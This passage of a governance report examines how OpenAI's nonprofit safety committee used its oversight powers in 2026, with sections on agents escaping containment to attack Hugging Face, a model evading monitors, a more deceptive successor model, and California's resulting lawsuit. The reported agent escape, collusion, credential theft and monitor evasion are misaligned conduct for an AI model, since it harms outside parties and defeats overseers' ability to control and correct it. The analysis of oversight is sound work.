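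The memorandum lets the nonprofit's board settle disputes over resources but does not say who decides whether something is a safety matter. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon. A committee with a broad remit would have had good reason to review it, but the company could argue for a narrower remit on the grounds that choosing customers is a commercial decision.

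The coalition's remaining worry was the nonprofit's financial stake. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Obsolete cited a report in The Information that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a valuation of $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for speed when the public might need caution, and that it could bias the committee's decisions on releases.

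Paragraph 8 bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests, including the nonprofit's, in safety decisions. But the nonprofit plans to spend its wealth on charity, including research into diseases and protection against AI's risks, so a director could sincerely believe that a faster launch serves the mission by paying for more of that work. To make such reasoning easier to detect, the coalition wanted the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time of each decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission.

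## How the committee used its power, and the tests of 2026

On 12 May 2026, Zico Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had delayed models. In that federal lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, challenged its move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the trial transcript in a September report on whether OpenAI was keeping to the 2025 agreements.

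Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell reporters whether it had ever halted a release.

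This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that major releases normally wait for the committee to finish reviewing them, which fits the memorandum's approval right better than an occasional power to step in. But he spoke of "requesting" delays, as he had in 2025, so making requests was probably the committee's usual practice. OpenAI seems to have agreed each time, so nobody outside the company knows what would happen if management refused.

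The lack of pushback could mean that management takes the committee seriously, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept. To tell which, outsiders would need to know which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, since a two-day wait for a test result and a two-month wait to fix a dangerous flaw would both count as delays. Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted that it gave little detail. It is also unclear whether the two formal requests came before or after the 2025 agreements.

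These gaps matter most for disputed releases. In February 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim. The committee may have delayed that model, questioned it or let it through without comment.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it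 to law enforcement.

Not For Private Gain listed several earlier points at which OpenAI could have acted. The agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May, the day Kolter testified. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's monitors for checking its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

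None of these was a decision about a release. The committee's best-known power, to delay releases, applies when management wants to launch a model and has test results to show. Here the danger came from the testing itself, so the agents could still have attacked Hugging Face even if the committee had blocked every OpenAI release in 2026.

But the committee's remit also includes model development, so its approval right could cover how the company tests dangerous models. The committee could not realistically approve every evaluation, but it could require standards for isolating agents, monitoring them and stopping a test when something goes wrong. OpenAI has not said whether the committee required any such standards.

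OpenAI's written rules give the committee less basis for acting before a release. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI put no model in that category until September 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaching, largely covers models deployed outside the company, according to Not For Private Gain.

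According to Fortune, Kolter had already raised one risk from agents in November 2025, giving the example of an agent that reads malicious text on the internet and accidentally leaks data. That is a risk to users of a released product, whereas the agents in July attacked an outside company from inside OpenAI's tests.

It is not publicly known whether management told the committee about the earlier containment failures. On 24 July, after the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". If the committee had known about the earlier failures and let testing continue, it was overseeing a review of its own conduct. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent investigation of the agents'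 behavior the same day, but it did not cover OpenAI's governance.

### The training slowdown and Astra's release

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the attack to strengthen isolation and monitoring, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for longer. It restarted the largest of these on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

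A second concern was Astra, OpenAI's next major model, which had not been involved in the attack. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

In a post on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

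There was a reasonable case for releasing Astra. It refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

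But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had seen this evasion mostly in tests where it told the model to evade the monitors. Still, Astra's good behavior in other tests is less reassuring if the model is better at hiding bad behavior. OpenAI created the committee to make this kind of judgment, weighing good test results against the difficulty of monitoring the model.

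Neither of OpenAI's two September posts mentions the committee, although the company announced in 2024 that the committee had reviewed o1, a model with a much lower risk rating. Leadership decides on safeguards, but if the approval right works as the memorandum describes, the committee must at least have allowed Astra's release. There is no public record of what the committee asked or decided.

The committee's view mattered more than usual because OpenAI had no detailed standard for a Critical model. The company had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain pointed out in September that it had not done so. In the coalition's view, OpenAI was therefore improvising Astra's safeguards. OpenAI had promised the committee in 2024 the power to approve its launch criteria, and Astra's launch needed agreed criteria more than any other.

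Later that month, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns from the company's researchers.

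This is a clear public example of OpenAI holding back a model for safety reasons, but the decision looks like management's. The committee may have pressed for it in private. If it did not, the case is weak evidence of the committee's power, because a power to overrule management matters only when the two disagree. Jackson welcomed the outcome but objected to a private company making a "seemingly unilateral decision" about a potentially dangerous product. More involvement by the committee would not fully answer that objection, since the committee is also part of OpenAI.

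### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the US government's testing body. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role.

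Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he is the second director, after Kolter, to serve solely on the nonprofit's board. The memorandum required a second such director by late October. David Vélez and Robin Vince, appointed in July, did not count because they joined both boards. OpenAI also put Christiano on the committee, which it did not have to do. If the other four members have stayed, the committee now has five, which makes an even split less likely. Three of the five still sit on the company's board.

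Christiano (2026) explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He cautioned that these numbers expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

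Christiano's argument has two parts. First, AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, perhaps within several months and perhaps not for several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He thought this could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than the field had made in nearly a decade. Second, developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility.

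If he is right, much of the danger would arise before any release, because OpenAI could automate its research with models it never sells, and the committee would need to use its authority over development. Christiano's list of steps a company could take by itself included slowing development "as necessary", though he thought acceptable safety would also require coordination between companies and governments. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders have been able to verify little about the committee's own work.

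### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote to the committee, to the Safety Advisory Group and to the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

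In the letter, the three responded to several allegations. They denied leaking information for a press article about a new technique that might make models harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni said their contacts with outside groups were part of their jobs and followed the norms of the time. Balesni said he had coordinated his work on industry-wide limits with board members and senior executives. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and said she had asked the IT department to remove that access. She said she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. The three also said that OpenAI had never raised with them a rumored allegation about a board-level memo. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute and can't by itself establish whether the dismissals were justified.

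Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI acted on at least part of the first request in November, when it announced the embedded assessments.

Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they are relevant to Caputo's argument that a board depends on staff whom management can remove. The committee needs safety researchers to tell it when management is wrong, and they may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs. OpenAI could treat a dismissal as an ordinary personnel matter, but the committee would have good reason to ask about it if it affects who can raise safety concerns. Whether the committee can demand an answer depends on how OpenAI defines "safety and security".

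### A part-time committee

Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee's part-time board members could supervise OpenAI on their own. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. Kolter confirmed at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. In September it still had no chief executive. Nathan Calvin, one of the report's five signatories, had been cautiously optimistic about the committee in 2025, but his optimism had depended partly on its being able to hire staff.

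Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders did not see oversight as the nonprofit's job. That may be too harsh, because Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research. The committee doesn't need to conduct such research, but it does need people who can read test results critically and follow up between meetings.

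The committee may be borrowing OpenAI employees, as the memorandum allows. Borrowed staff would help with the workload, but they would be checking their own employer. Christiano adds expertise, though he also has a government job. Another member, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.

OpenAI could answer some of these criticisms in its first annual report on its mission. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when the coalition wrote in September asking OpenAI to disclose the committee's staff and budget, when and how it had used its powers, and what management had told the committee before the Hugging Face attack. But the memorandum requires the report only to show progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could probably comply without describing the committee's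 work.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety, over the Hugging Face attack.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public by promising strict controls. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

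Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is correct, and management reported the incidents, the committee had many to ask about. Bonta says the company refused to give him detailed information about all of them and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI had given a different account before the suit. Its spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" in July, and in September OpenAI said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. The September statement partly supports Bonta, who complains that OpenAI removes such safeguards during testing. A company has good reason to remove them, since it needs to know what a model can do without them, but it then has to contain the model in some other way.

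Bonta can win under the laws he is relying on without proving a breach of the memorandum. He is asking for civil penalties and an injunction that could restrict how OpenAI tests its models as well as what it releases. The complaint's opening refers to the nonprofit and the company together as "OpenAI" and does not separate the committee's responsibility from management's. It also includes a warning, attributed to current and former OpenAI employees, about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The wording matches a sentence in Christiano's statement on joining the committee.
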